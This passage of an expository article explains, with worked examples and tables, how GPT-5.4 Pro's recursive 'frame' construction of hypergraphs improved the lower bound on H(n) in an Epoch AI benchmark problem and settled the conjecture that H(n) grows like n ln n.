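So H(20) was between 64 and 71. Page's value equals the tree's at n = 15, 16 and 17 and is larger in every other row of the full list.

His construction leaves the leading term at ½ n log₂ n. The background document describes the gain over k_n as a term of order log n, which understates it. Page's formula gives a gain of 4 vertices at n = 24, 8 at n = 48 and 16 at n = 96, so along this sequence the gain grows in proportion to n. As a percentage of k_n, the gain shrinks from 5.3% to 4.5% to 4%, and it is zero whenever n is a power of two.

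### Why a computer could not simply search

The obvious alternative to a clever construction is to test every candidate. For n = 15 and 45 vertices, Brian counts about 3.3 × 10¹⁶³ candidates, each consisting of 15 edges chosen from the 511,738,760,544 possible sets of 14 or 15 vertices. If edges may have anywhere from 8 to 15 vertices, the number rises to about 7.1 × 10¹⁶⁴.

This count includes hypergraphs that differ only in how their vertices are numbered. There are about 10⁵⁶ ways to number 45 vertices, so a program that skipped these duplicates would still have to check at least 10¹⁰⁷ candidates. At 10¹⁸ checks per second, that would take on the order of 10⁸² years.

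The estimate applies to exhaustive search. A program that searches only hypergraphs with a prescribed pattern has far fewer to check. Brian thought Page's work suggested this approach, in which a solver would first have to find a good pattern.

### Three versions of the problem

Epoch AI posed the problem at three levels of difficulty, which are recorded in an archived copy of its problem page. Two levels require a single hypergraph with a budget of 20 and at most 20 edges. The warm-up sets the minimum at 64 vertices, and Page's thesis already contained such a hypergraph. Nobody had found one with the 66 or more vertices required for the single challenge.

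The limit of 20 edges does not make the problem harder, because a solver can delete superfluous edges until at most 20 are left. It also keeps the answer easy to check, since a set of 20 edges has only 1,048,575 non-empty subsets.

Brian chose n = 20 as a compromise. Exhaustive search already becomes infeasible at n = 8 or 9, but he wanted a target at least two vertices above the best known value, so that a trivial improvement would not be enough, and well below the upper bound, in case no larger hypergraph existed. Meeting both conditions required n to be about 15 or more, while a much larger n would have made answers slow to check. At n = 20, the best known value was 64 and the upper bound was 71, and he considered 66 a safe target.

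The full problem, the benchmark question GPT-5.4 Pro answered, asks for c × k_n vertices, starting no later than n = 15. The answer must be a Python function that returns the edges as text and finishes within 10 minutes on a typical laptop for every n up to 100.

One extra vertex is enough at n = 15 but not for general n, because a fixed gain becomes negligible relative to k_n as n grows. The gain has to grow in proportion to k_n, which means raising the leading coefficient above ½.

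The prompt in the current version of Epoch AI's page still measures the improvement against k_n and doesn't mention Page's values. At n = 20, a construction with 61 vertices could therefore meet the requirement even though Page had reached 64, so an answer to the full problem need not improve on the best known value at every n. Page's hypergraphs did not already solve the full problem, because they are no larger than the trees at n = 15, 16 and 17, or at any later power of two, so no constant above 1 works for them.

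A general method does not necessarily solve the single challenge. The Lean version of GPT-5.4 Pro's argument on Reservoir meets the full problem's requirement with c = 26/25, but its construction has 65 vertices at n = 20, one more than Page's and one short of the 66 the single challenge required.

### Who had tried, and how hard it looked

Before any AI system solved the problem, Brian estimated for Epoch that about ten mathematicians knew it well and that five to ten had seriously tried to solve it. His background document mentions Page's thesis, Lauren Ostrea's computer search and continued correspondence with Larson. Jörg Brendle, a co-author of the earlier paper on subseries, had worked on closely related ideas since 2019. Tristan van der Vlugt had recently corresponded with Brian about the same group of questions.

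Brian reported a consensus among those interested in the problem that improving either bound would take "some kind of conceptual breakthrough", but he estimated that an expert would need only one to three months to solve it. According to Epoch AI, the estimates assume full-time work, and across the pilot collection they range from one to four weeks up to three to ten years, so Brian's was among the shorter ones. The problem had been open for more than six years, but only a handful of people had worked on it, and two of the efforts Brian describes were student projects.

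He also estimated a 95–99% chance that the problem was solvable as stated. He was not certain because the trees might already have had the right leading coefficient, in which case no constant above 1 would have worked.

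## The construction that beat the old lower bound

In the transcript that Epoch AI published, GPT-5.4 Pro's first reply keeps the recursive idea behind Brian and Larson's trees. Both methods build a large hypergraph by joining smaller ones and adding vertices that lie in every edge of several of them. The trees join two smaller hypergraphs at a time, while the new construction can join four, which allows more ways to place the added vertices.

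### Frames and the substitution lemma

We start with several hypergraphs, called blocks, that have no vertices in common. Block i has a budget of n_i, and we want to join the blocks into one hypergraph whose budget is the sum n_1 + n_2 + ... + n_t. Putting them side by side achieves this but adds no vertices, so we also add outer vertices. Each outer vertex has a support, a set of two or more blocks, and lies in every edge of those blocks and in no other edge. In the tree T_n, for example, the two smaller trees are the blocks, and each trunk vertex is an outer vertex supported on both.

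With too many outer vertices, the construction would exceed its budget. GPT-5.4 Pro calls a list of supports a "frame" if it is safe to use. To define this, the model shrinks each block to a single edge with n_i vertices of its own, because no edge of block i can have more than n_i. These edges overlap only in the outer vertices. The list is a frame if, for every set T of blocks, when only the outer vertices whose support lies inside T are kept, no choice of edges from T uniquely covers more vertices than the sum of the budgets in T.

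The chosen edges already account for the budgets of their own blocks, so in practice this condition requires the outer vertices they uniquely cover to fit within the budgets of the blocks in T that we leave out.

The substitution lemma states that if the supports form a frame, the joined hypergraph stays within n_1 + n_2 + ... + n_t. To prove it, take any choice of edges from the joined hypergraph. Call a block idle if the choice includes none of its edges, active if it includes exactly one, and crowded if it includes two or more.

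An outer vertex with a crowded block in its support lies in at least two chosen edges, so it doesn't count. Each crowded block therefore contributes only its own vertices, at most n_i of them.

Let T be the set of idle and active blocks. Each active block contributes the vertices of one edge, again at most n_i. An outer vertex counts only if its support lies inside T and contains exactly one active block. The frame condition counts these same outer vertices when we choose the active blocks' edges from T, so the blocks in T and these outer vertices together contribute at most the sum of the budgets in T. Adding the crowded blocks gives at most n_1 + n_2 + ... + n_t, which proves the lemma.

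The blocks can be any hypergraphs that stay within their budgets. They don't have to come from the same construction.

### Two blocks give the old recurrence

With two blocks of budgets a and b, every outer vertex must be supported on both. If only the first block is active, all the outer vertices count, and they have to fit within the idle block's budget b. If only the second is active, they have to fit within a. The largest possible number of outer vertices is therefore the smaller of a and b, and the lemma gives

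H(a + b) ≥ H(a) + H(b) + min(a, b).

Taking a = ⌊n/2⌋ and b = ⌊(n+1)/2⌋ and starting from a single vertex gives the recurrence for k_n.

Better starting blocks improve on k_n a little without a new kind of frame. Lauren Ostrea's search had found a 17-vertex hypergraph with a budget of 7, one vertex more than T_7. Joining it to T_8, which has 20 vertices, and adding 7 outer vertices gives 44 vertices at n = 15, one more than k_15.

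To beat k_n by a constant factor, a construction has to gain something at every level of the recursion. If we keep halving n until we reach small blocks, the number of blocks is proportional to n, so an extra vertex in each block adds a total proportional to n. But k_n grows like n log n, so that gain, as a fraction of k_n, shrinks towards zero as n grows.

### Thirteen outer vertices for four blocks

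Halving twice also produces four blocks. If each block has a budget of 3, the old method adds 12 outer vertices. Three are supported on blocks 1 and 2, three on blocks 3 and 4, and six on all four.

Suppose only blocks 1 and 2 are active. The outer vertices on blocks 3 and 4 lie in no chosen edge, and every other outer vertex lies in two. No outer vertex counts, so the total is at most 6, below the allowed 12. The same bound holds when only blocks 3 and 4 are active. Brian told Epoch AI that the solution "eliminates an inefficiency in our lower-bound construction", and the four-block version does so in these two cases.

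GPT-5.4 Pro's gadget treats all four blocks alike. It has 13 outer vertices: one for each of the six pairs of blocks, one for each of the four triples, and three for the full set. The table shows how many vertices count when some blocks are active and the rest are idle, assuming each chosen edge has the full three vertices in its own block.

| Active blocks | In the blocks | On pairs | On triples | On all four | Total |
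|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

For the second row, let blocks 1 and 2 be active. Four pairs ({1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}) and two triples ({1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}) contain exactly one of them. The full set contains both active blocks, so its three vertices don't count.

Crowded blocks only lower the totals. If one block is crowded, it contributes at most 3, and only three pairs and one triple avoid it. The total is then at most 9, 11 or 12 when one, two or three of the other blocks are active, respectively. If two blocks are crowded, only one pair avoids them both, and the total is at most 10 or 12. If three or four are crowded, no outer vertex can count, and the blocks contribute at most 12. The gadget is therefore a frame for four blocks, each with a budget of 3.

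The numbers 1, 1 and 3 are the only ones that fill the budget in every row. Suppose each block has budget m, and we add x outer vertices for each pair, y for each triple and z for the full set. The outer vertices that count then have to equal the budgets of the idle blocks, which gives three equations:

- three active blocks: 3x = m
- two active blocks: 4x + 2y = 2m
- one active block: 3x + 3y + z = 3m

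The solution is x = y = m/3 and z = m. These are whole numbers only when m is a multiple of 3, so 3 is the smallest budget for which the pattern works.

A frame for four blocks of budget 3 can have at most 13 outer vertices. This follows from Brian and Larson's averaging argument, applied with each block shrunk to one edge. For four edges, the weights of all the choices add up to 8⅓, and each vertex contributes 4 to the weighted total. With a limit of 12 per choice, there can be at most 12 × 8⅓ / 4 = 25 vertices. The blocks account for 12 of them, leaving at most 13 outer vertices.

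The same calculation shows why the old method has only 12. Its two bad choices each waste 6 and have weight 1/3, so the weighted waste is 4, which is equivalent to one vertex. GPT-5.4 Pro later used these weights to generalise the gadget to any number of blocks.

### A worked example with n = 12

GPT-5.4 Pro's reply doesn't work through the case n = 12, but it is the simplest one to calculate. Each block is a copy of T_3, which has 5 vertices, 3 edges and a budget of 3. Four copies have 20 vertices and 12 edges. Adding the 13 outer vertices gives

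4 × 5 + 13 = 33

vertices within a budget of 12. The old tree T_12 has 32, and the upper bound is 37. T_12 also contains four copies of T_3, so the whole gain comes from the outer vertices.

A better hypergraph is available at n = 12. Brian and Larson already had 14-vertex hypergraphs with a budget of 6, and joining two of them with 6 outer vertices gives 34 vertices.

### Budgets that are not multiples of 12

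We can combine two frames on the same four blocks by adding their budgets and taking all their outer vertices together. Each count in the combined frame is the sum of two counts within their limits, so the result is also a frame. Combining q copies of the 13-vertex gadget therefore gives a frame for four blocks of budget 3q, with 13q outer vertices.

Any n can be written as 12q + t, where the remainder t is between 0 and 11. We divide the extra budget t among the four blocks as evenly as possible, and GPT-5.4 Pro's reply gives a leftover gadget for each case. In the table, 123 stands for an outer vertex supported on blocks 1, 2 and 3.

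| t | Extra budget of blocks 1 to 4 | Outer vertices added | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 34 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 234 twice | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | each triple once | 4 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 123; 1234 three times | 4 |
| 6 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 12, 34, 123, 124; 1234 twice | 6 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 23, 24, 34, 123; 1234 twice | 6 |
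| 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | each triple twice | 8 |
| 9 | 2, 2, 2, 3 | 12, 13, 23; each triple once; 1234 twice | 9 |
| 10 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | those for t = 4 and t = 6 | 10 |
| 11 | 2, 3, 3, 3 | those for t = 4 and t = 7 | 10 |

The reply describes the frame condition as "a finite check" without showing the working. Every row passes this check, which is short. There are 65 cases per row, because each block is idle, active or crowded, and at least one block must be active for an outer vertex to count.

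The row for t = 6 is useful even without copies of the main gadget. Its four blocks have budgets 1, 1, 2 and 2 and contain 1, 1, 3 and 3 vertices. Adding the 6 outer vertices gives 14, which equals H(6). Apart from the labels, this is the hypergraph that Page's construction gives. If we number the edges so that the blocks contain edge 1, edge 2, edges 3 and 4, and edges 5 and 6, the supports 123, 34 and 124 become his three groups of four neighbouring edges around the circle.

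For n = 15, the benchmark's starting point, we have q = 1 and t = 3. The four blocks have budgets 3, 4, 4 and 4. They are a copy of T_3 and three copies of the eight-vertex tree T_4. The main gadget adds 13 outer vertices, and the leftover gadget adds two more, supported on the three larger blocks. The total is

5 + 3 × 8 + 15 = 44,

against 43 for the tree and an upper bound of 49.

A few cases illustrate the budget. If one of the larger blocks is active and the rest are idle, the chosen edge has 4 vertices in its block, 9 from the main gadget and the 2 extra ones, for a total of 15. If two larger blocks are active, the extra vertices lie in two chosen edges, so they are not counted, and the total is 8 + 6 = 14. If only the copy of T_3 is active, the total is at most 3 + 9 = 12.

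### The recurrence and the constant 57/56

The reply combines the two-block and four-block frames in one recurrence. Let A_1 = 1. For larger n, A_n is the larger of two values:

- the two-block value, ⌊n/2⌋ + A_⌊n/2⌋ + A_⌊(n+1)/2⌋
- the four-block value, which is the sum of A over four nearly equal parts of n, plus 13q, plus the number of leftover vertices for t

The four-block value is available from n = 4. By the substitution lemma, H(n) is at least A_n for every n.

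For the benchmark question, the model proved that A_n ≥ (57/56) × k_n for every n from 15 on.

For n from 15 to 59, the proof consists of calculating A_n and k_n and comparing them. The ratio A_n/k_n is smallest at n = 32, where it is 114/112 = 57/56. It isn't surprising that the minimum occurs at a power of two, because the trees are relatively strong there.

For n ≥ 60 the proof is by induction. If n = 4m + r, where r is 0, 1, 2 or 3, then the four parts of n are each m or m + 1. They are therefore at least 15, and we can assume the inequality for all of them. Applying the old recurrence twice expresses k_n as the sum of k over the same four parts plus a number of trunk vertices, so we can compare how many vertices each construction adds when it joins the parts.

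| r | Added in k_n | Added by the four-block frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4m | 4m + ⌊m/3⌋ |
| 1 | 4m | 4m + ⌊(m+1)/3⌋ |
| 2 | 4m + 1 | 4m + 1 + ⌊(m+2)/3⌋ |
| 3 | 4m + 2 | 4m + 2 + ⌊m/3⌋ |

The four-block frame adds about m/3 more vertices than the trees do. To preserve the factor 57/56, it only has to add 1/56 more, which is roughly m/14. At m = 15, the frame gains at least 5 vertices and needs fewer than 2. The parts are larger than their counterparts in the trees by at least the factor 57/56, and so are the added vertices, which gives

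H(n) ≥ A_n ≥ (57/56) × k_n for all n ≥ 15.

The constant is small because it has to hold at n = 32 as well as everywhere else. A later version of the construction, hosted in Lean on Reservoir, raises it to 26/25. The starting point could also be lower, since calculating A_n for smaller n shows that 57/56 already works from n = 9. At n = 8, the recurrence and the tree both give 20.

### The Python function

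The benchmark asked for a program, and the reply includes one that follows the recurrence directly. In outline, it works like this:

```
for m = 2 to n:
    compute the two-block value
    if m >= 4, compute the four-block value
    store the larger one as A[m] and remember which frame gave it

build(m):
    if m = 1, return one vertex in one edge
    build the two or four parts and renumber their edges
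    for each outer vertex in the frame:
        put it in every edge of the blocks in its support
    return the joined hypergraph
```

While building the hypergraph, the program stores each vertex as the set of edges that contain it. This makes outer vertices easy to add, since the program only has to combine the edge numbers of the supporting blocks. At the end, it converts these sets into a list of vertices for each edge and prints the lists in the format Epoch asked for.

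The output always has exactly n edges, because a single vertex comes with one edge and joining blocks adds no new ones. For n = 100, the largest size covered by Epoch's 10-minute limit, the hypergraph has 444 vertices, compared with k_100 = 416. The running time is proportional to the length of the output, so the construction finishes within the limit.

Checking that output by brute force is infeasible because 100 edges have more than 10³⁰ non-empty subsets, but the substitution lemma guarantees that the hypergraph stays within its limit.

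### Where older hypergraphs were still larger

At n = 20, the program's recurrence has two options. Two blocks of budget 10 give 10 + 26 + 26 = 62 vertices. Four blocks of budget 5 give 4 × 10 + 21 = 61. So A_20 is 62, which is more than the tree's 60 but fewer than the 64 vertices Page reached in 2021 and the 66 that Epoch's single challenge required.

The answer still meets the full problem's requirement, since 57/56 of k_20 is just over 61.

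The table gives more values of A_n next to the bounds in Brian's background document for Epoch AI.

| n | Tree (k_n) | Page | A_n | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 43 | 43 | 44 | 49 |
| 16 | 48 | 48 | 49 | 54 |
| 18 | 53 | 56 | 55 | 62 |
| 20 | 60 | 64 | 62 | 71 |
| 22 | 67 | 72 | 71 | 81 |
| 24 | 76 | 80 | 82 | 90 |
| 26 | 83 | 88 | 87 | 100 |
| 28 | 92 | 96 | 94 | 109 |
| 30 | 101 | 104 | 104 | 119 |

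For n from 15 to 30, the first answer's value A_n is larger than Page's six times, equal to it five times and smaller five times. But unlike Page's values, A_n is larger than the tree bound at every power of two from n = 16 on.

Some of the shortfall comes from the program rather than the lemma. The program considers only two or four nearly equal parts, and it builds every block itself. At n = 28, for instance, we could use four copies of Ostrea's 17-vertex hypergraph as the blocks. The frame adds 30 outer vertices, so the total is 4 × 17 + 30 = 98, more than Page's 96 or the program's 94.

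### The gain for large n

The factor 57/56 understates how much the construction gains when n is large. In its second reply, GPT-5.4 Pro calculated the growth rate of A_n. One four-way split of n adds about 13n/12 outer vertices, while two rounds of halving add about n. At the next level, the four blocks, each a quarter the size, together add about 13n/12 again.

The recursion has about log₄ n such levels, which is half of log₂ n, so

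A_n = (13/24) n log₂ n + O(n),

where O(n) stands for an error of at most a constant times n. The leading term of k_n is (12/24) n log₂ n. The ratio of A_n to k_n therefore approaches 13/12, a gain of about 8.3%.

It approaches this limit slowly, because the terms of order n still matter when n is large. The gain is 2.1% at n = 16, 3.5% at n = 64, 5.1% at n = 1,024 and only about 6.6% at n = 1,048,576.

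The four-block gadget raises the lower bound's coefficient of n ln n from about 0.72 to about 0.78, while the conjecture requires 1. The gadget already uses the full budget when no block is crowded. Much of the unused budget comes from choices that put several edges in the same block. For example, if all the chosen edges lie in one block, they can uniquely cover at most about a quarter of the vertices that the budget allows.

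## The exact growth rate of H(n)

Joining more than four blocks at a time raises the lower bound further. In the third reply of Epoch AI's published transcript, GPT-5.4 Pro extends its gadget to any number of blocks and shows that the coefficient of n ln n can get as close to 1 as we like. Brian and Larson's upper bound rules out a coefficient above 1, so the two results prove their conjecture.

### Joining any number of blocks

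Take t blocks, each with a budget of m. For every set of s blocks, where s is at least 2, add

m / C(t − 1, s − 1)

outer vertices supported on exactly those blocks. With t = 4 and m = 3, this gives one vertex for each pair of blocks, one for each triple and three for the full set, which is the 13-vertex gadget. With t = 2 it gives m vertices on both blocks, like the trunk of a tree in the 2019 construction.

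By the substitution lemma, we only need to check that the outer vertices that count always fit within the idle blocks' budgets. Suppose that *a* blocks are active (one chosen edge), *i* are idle (no chosen edges) and the rest are crowded (two or more).

An outer vertex counts if its support consists of one active block and at least one idle block. There are a ways to pick the active block and C(i, j) ways to pick j idle ones. Each of these supports has j + 1 blocks and therefore m / C(t − 1, j) vertices. The number of outer vertices that count is

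m × a × [C(i, 1)/C(t − 1, 1) + C(i, 2)/C(t − 1, 2) + ... + C(i, i)/C(t − 1, i)].

GPT-5.4 Pro simplifies the sum in brackets with an identity that it quotes without proof:

C(r, 0)/C(N, 0) + C(r, 1)/C(N, 1) + ... + C(r, r)/C(N, r) = (N + 1)/(N − r + 1).

A short proof uses a shuffled pack of N cards, r red and the rest black. The first j cards are equally likely to be any set of j cards, so the probability that they are all red is C(r, j)/C(N, j). Adding these probabilities from j = 0 to r gives 1 plus the average number of red cards before the first black one. Each red card comes before all N − r black cards with probability 1/(N − r + 1), so that average is r/(N − r + 1). Adding 1 gives the right-hand side.

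In our case N = t − 1 and r = i, so the full sum is t/(t − i). The sum in brackets leaves out the term for j = 0, which is 1, and so equals i/(t − i). The number of outer vertices that count is therefore

m × i × a/(t − i).

The active blocks are among the t − i blocks that aren't idle, so a/(t − i) is at most 1. At most m × i outer vertices count, and m × i is the combined budget of the idle blocks. If no block is crowded, the outer vertices that count use the whole budget.

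To find the total number of outer vertices, we note that there are C(t, s) sets of s blocks, and that C(t, s)/C(t − 1, s − 1) = t/s. All the supports of size s together have mt/s vertices. Adding up from s = 2 to t gives mt × (h_t − 1), where h_t is the t-th harmonic number. So whenever m makes all the numbers whole,

H(tm) ≥ t × H(m) + tm × (h_t − 1).

A small example uses three blocks with m = 2. Each of the three pairs of blocks has one outer vertex and the full set has two, for a total of five. If the blocks are copies of the tree T_2, which has three vertices, the result has 3 × 3 + 5 = 14 vertices and a budget of 6. H(6) is also 14, and Page's construction gives the same hypergraph. Using three copies of this hypergraph as blocks, with m = 6, requires 15 outer vertices and gives a total of 3 × 14 + 15 = 57 at n = 18. Page had 56, and the program in GPT-5.4 Pro's first reply gives 55.

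The advantage over joining two blocks at a time increases with t. Joining ten blocks of budget 252 in pairs, as in the trees, adds 3,780 outer vertices, while joining all ten at once adds 4,861.

### From one join to a growth rate

If the combined budget of the blocks is n, one join adds n × (h_t − 1) vertices. We can build each block in the same way from t smaller blocks. The budgets at the next level still add up to n, so that level adds about n × (h_t − 1) vertices too. We can divide n by t about ln n / ln t times before the blocks become trivial. For each fixed t this gives

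H(n) ≥ [(h_t − 1)/ln t] × n ln n − O(n),

where the constant in the error term depends on t.

The reply gives the recurrence only for budgets that make every number of outer vertices an integer, and these budgets grow quickly with t. The smallest suitable block budget is 3 for t = 4, 252 for t = 10, and about 7 × 10³⁸ for t = 100. Rounding the numbers of outer vertices down extends the argument to every n. Leaving out outer vertices can't violate the frame condition, and each join loses less than one vertex per set of blocks, so fewer than 2^t in total. If n isn't a multiple of t, we drop the remainder, which also reduces each join by at most an amount that depends only on t. The number of joins is at most proportional to n, so these losses fit into the O(n) term.

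The table gives the resulting coefficients and compares them with the trees.

| Blocks per join (t) | Vertices added per unit of budget (h_t − 1) | Coefficient of n ln n | Factor over k_n for large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.721 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.083 | 0.781 | 1.083 |
| 10 | 1.929 | 0.838 | 1.161 |
| 100 | 4.187 | 0.909 | 1.261 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.393 | 0.969 | 1.344 |
| Limit | no limit | 1 | 1.386 |

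GPT-5.4 Pro's reply also lists coefficients of n log₂ n, which are the n ln n coefficients multiplied by ln 2. With log₂, the coefficient for t = 100 is 0.630 and the limit is ln 2, or about 0.693.

The coefficient tends to 1 because h_t is close to ln t + 0.577, which makes (h_t − 1)/ln t roughly 1 − 0.423/ln t. Since the logarithm grows slowly, a coefficient of 0.99 requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ blocks per join.

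The losses at each level explain both the limit and the slow approach to it. For H(n) to grow exactly like n ln n, a join of t blocks would have to add n ln t vertices. It adds only n × (h_t − 1), which falls short by 0.193n for t = 2, 0.303n for t = 4 and 0.374n for t = 10. The shortfall never exceeds 0.423n. Larger joins lose a little more at each level but need far fewer levels. For n around a million, joining in pairs takes about 20 levels, and joining ten blocks at a time takes six.

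### The proof of the conjecture

To show that H(n)/(n ln n) is above 0.9 for all large n, we fix t = 100, which gives a coefficient of 0.909. The O(n) error becomes negligible compared with n ln n as n grows, so the ratio eventually stays above 0.9. The same reasoning works for any target below 1 if we fix a large enough t.

In the other direction, Brian and Larson's bound H(n) ≤ n × h_n implies that the ratio is at most h_n/ln n, which tends to 1. Therefore

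H(n)/(n ln n) → 1,

which is equivalent to the conjecture H(n) = n ln n + o(n log n).

We have to fix t before letting n grow, because the error term may increase very quickly with t. The proof uses a different family of hypergraphs for each target coefficient, and no fixed t gives a coefficient of 1.

Since the leading coefficient of k_n is 1/(2 ln 2), the ratio H(n)/k_n tends to 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. For large n, the largest hypergraphs therefore have nearly 39% more vertices than the trees. The inequality H(n) ≥ c × k_n holds for all large enough n if c is less than 2 ln 2, but not if c is greater.

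The requirement that the improvement start by n = 15 restricts c much more. At n = 16 the tree has 48 vertices and the upper bound is 54, so no c greater than 54/48 = 1.125 can satisfy the benchmark question. The 26/25 in Reservoir's Lean version is therefore closer to the best possible constant than a comparison with 1.386 would suggest.

We can also state the result in terms of the number of vertices. If a hypergraph has N vertices, none of them isolated, some choice of edges uniquely covers at least about N/ln N of them. The 2019 upper bound already guaranteed this for large N. The trees showed that no guarantee could exceed about 1.386 × N/ln N, and the new hypergraphs lower that factor from 1.386 to 1. For a million vertices, the upper-bound formula guarantees a choice that uniquely covers more than 83,900.

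Computer scientists call the task of finding the best such choice "unique coverage". Demaine and his co-authors proved, under an assumption about computational complexity, that no efficient algorithm can always approximate the best answer to within a certain power of log n. Their theorem concerns how hard it is to find a good choice in a given hypergraph, whereas H(n) measures how good the best choice is in the least favourable hypergraph.

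### Why the two bounds meet

Brian told Epoch AI that the solution "in some sense mirrors the intricacy of our upper-bound construction" and that he wanted to better understand why it works so well. Brian did not give the explanation below, but it follows from the two proofs, and readers can check each step by hand.

Suppose a hypergraph can contain fractions of a vertex. For every non-empty set of s edges out of n, we add a vertex of weight 1/C(n − 1, s − 1) that lies in exactly those edges. The table shows how much weight each choice of edges uniquely covers when n = 4.

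| Edges containing the vertex | Number of such sets | Weight of each | 1 edge chosen | 2 chosen | 3 chosen | 4 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total uniquely covered | | | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Every choice uses the full budget of 4. The total weight is 4 + 6/3 + 4/3 + 1 = 8⅓, which equals the upper bound 4 × h_4.

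The card identity shows that this happens for every n. If we choose a of the n edges, a vertex counts when exactly one of them contains it and any other edges containing it come from the remaining n − a. The calculation is the same as for blocks, except that the j = 0 term is included because a vertex may lie in just one edge. The identity gives n/a, and multiplying by the a choices for that one edge gives n. The total weight of all sets of size s is C(n, s)/C(n − 1, s − 1) = n/s, so summing over s gives the whole hypergraph a weight of n × h_n.

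Brian and Larson's averaging proof uses the same weights, but assigns them to choices of edges rather than to vertices. The weights work in both places because unique coverage is symmetric. A vertex corresponds to the set of edges that contain it, and a choice is also a set of edges. The choice uniquely covers the vertex when the two sets have exactly one edge in common, and exchanging the sets doesn't change this condition. In the averaging proof, we fix a vertex, and the weights of the choices that uniquely cover it add up to n. In the fractional construction, we fix a choice, and the weights of the vertices that it uniquely covers also add up to n. For example, the table's entries for two chosen edges (2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0) are the same as those for a vertex in two edges in the averaging proof.

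Finding the heaviest fractional hypergraph on n edges and finding the best weighted average of the constraints are dual linear programs. The value of any solution to one bounds the value of every solution to the other, so if two solutions have equal values, both are optimal. Here both values are n × h_n.

The restriction to n edges is necessary. If we allowed N edges and multiplied all the weights by n/N, every choice would still use a budget of n, but the total weight would be n × h_N, which grows without bound as N increases. This can't happen with whole vertices, because removing superfluous edges leaves at most n edges.

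The weights represent numbers of vertices, so they must be whole numbers in an actual hypergraph. For n = 2 they are, and the construction is T_2, which has three vertices. For every larger n, some of the weights are fractions. Multiplying the weights by a common factor m removes the fractions but also raises the budget. The resulting hypergraph has t edges, a budget of tm and tm × h_t vertices. Its vertex count is below the upper bound for that budget, tm × h_tm, because it has far fewer edges than the budget allows.

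GPT-5.4 Pro's recursion adds the missing edges. After scaling, each edge has m vertices that are in no other edge, and the substitution lemma lets us replace them with a hypergraph of budget m, which can have many more than m vertices. The t-block frame is the scaled fractional construction with these vertices replaced. The replacement wastes some of the budget, but by the level-by-level count above, the waste is negligible compared with n ln n if t is large.

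A random construction can also handle the fractions. It takes t edges, multiplies the weights by m = 1,000 and rounds each result up or down at random so that its average value is unchanged. Each choice of edges uniquely covers 1,000t vertices on average. There are fewer than 2^t choices, and a standard probability bound shows that, for large t, it is likely that none exceeds its average by more than 5%. Some way of rounding therefore stays within the limit n = 1,050t and has about 1,000t × h_t vertices. This gives a leading coefficient of 1/1.05, or about 0.952, without recursion, and larger values of m bring it closer to 1. However, this argument only proves that suitable hypergraphs exist. The benchmark question asked for a program that outputs them, which the recursion provides.

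The Lean version on Reservoir calls the t-block frames "Lubell frames", presumably after David Lubell, who published a short proof of Sperner's theorem in 1966. The theorem gives the largest number of subsets of a finite set such that none contains another. Lubell's proof also weights subsets by reciprocals of binomial coefficients, and it obtains these weights by considering all orderings of the elements, much as the card argument does. Reservoir's *FrontierMathOpenHypergraphs* (2026) dates the Lean version's release to 13 March 2026, eight days after OpenAI released the model.

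### What the growth rate leaves open

The theorem determines only the leading term of H(n). The upper bound is about n ln n + 0.577n. Letting m in the random construction grow like (ln n)² gives a lower bound of n ln n − C × n ln ln n for some constant C. These bounds don't show whether H(n) stays within O(n) of n ln n or falls short by slightly more. The results Reservoir lists for the Lean version don't narrow this range, because their error term is O(n) only for a fixed number of blocks and a coefficient below 1.

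Finding exact values is a separate problem. The first value missing from the list in Brian's document for Epoch AI is H(8), which the general bounds limit to 20 or 21. The fractional construction doesn't help decide between them, because rounding matters too much at this size.

The original question about pairs of ideals also remains open. I(n) is the number of pairs that guarantees a single set choosing between the ideals in at least n of them, and Brian and Larson proved that

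k_{n−1} + 1 ≤ I(n) ≤ H(n − 1) + 1.

We now know that the ratio of the right-hand side to the left approaches 1.386, so at least one of the two inequalities must be far from exact for large n, though we don't know which. Lowering the leading term of the upper bound would require information about ideals that the hypergraph doesn't contain.

The new hypergraphs don't raise the lower bound on I(n) either, because they fail the stricter counting rule for ideals. Under that rule, a vertex also counts if several chosen edges contain it and all give it the same direction. The trees satisfy the rule because each trunk vertex is supported on two blocks, which can give it opposite directions.

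With three blocks, no assignment of directions can do this. In the 33-vertex example with a budget of 12, take an outer vertex supported on three of the four blocks, and pick from each of those blocks an edge with three vertices of its own. There are only two directions, so two of the three edges must agree on the outer vertex. If we choose just those two edges, they already uniquely cover 12 vertices, which is the whole budget, and the vertex they agree on makes 13. The same problem arises with every exact t-block frame for t above 2. A better lower bound on I(n) would need a different construction.

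The new theorem changes neither bound for conditionally convergent series, where the gap is even wider. Brian and Larson settled the version with infinitely many series by proving that some index set always sends infinitely many of them to infinity. The corresponding statement for infinitely many pairs of ideals is false.

Epoch AI announced that Brian planned to write up the solution for publication, possibly with further results based on the model's ideas, and that Barreto and Price could choose to be co-authors. Epoch AI promised to link any such work from the problem's page. On 22 November 2026 the page had no such links, and none of Brian, Larson, Barreto and Price appears to have released a paper on the new bound by then.

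## What the people asked and what the model contributed

Epoch AI published the conversation in which Barreto and Price got the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, so readers can see where each idea came from. Both results were complete by the end of the model's third reply. The three user messages up to that point contain goals, encouragement and a link to a paper, but no proof steps.

### The conversation

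In their first message, Barreto and Price told the model not to search the internet. They described the task as a test of whether it could find "non-trivial, novel and creative solutions" and asked for a full solution. They then gave the problem in a slightly shortened version of Epoch AI's official prompt. They added no mathematical information and ended with a reminder that the argument might need creative and novel elements.

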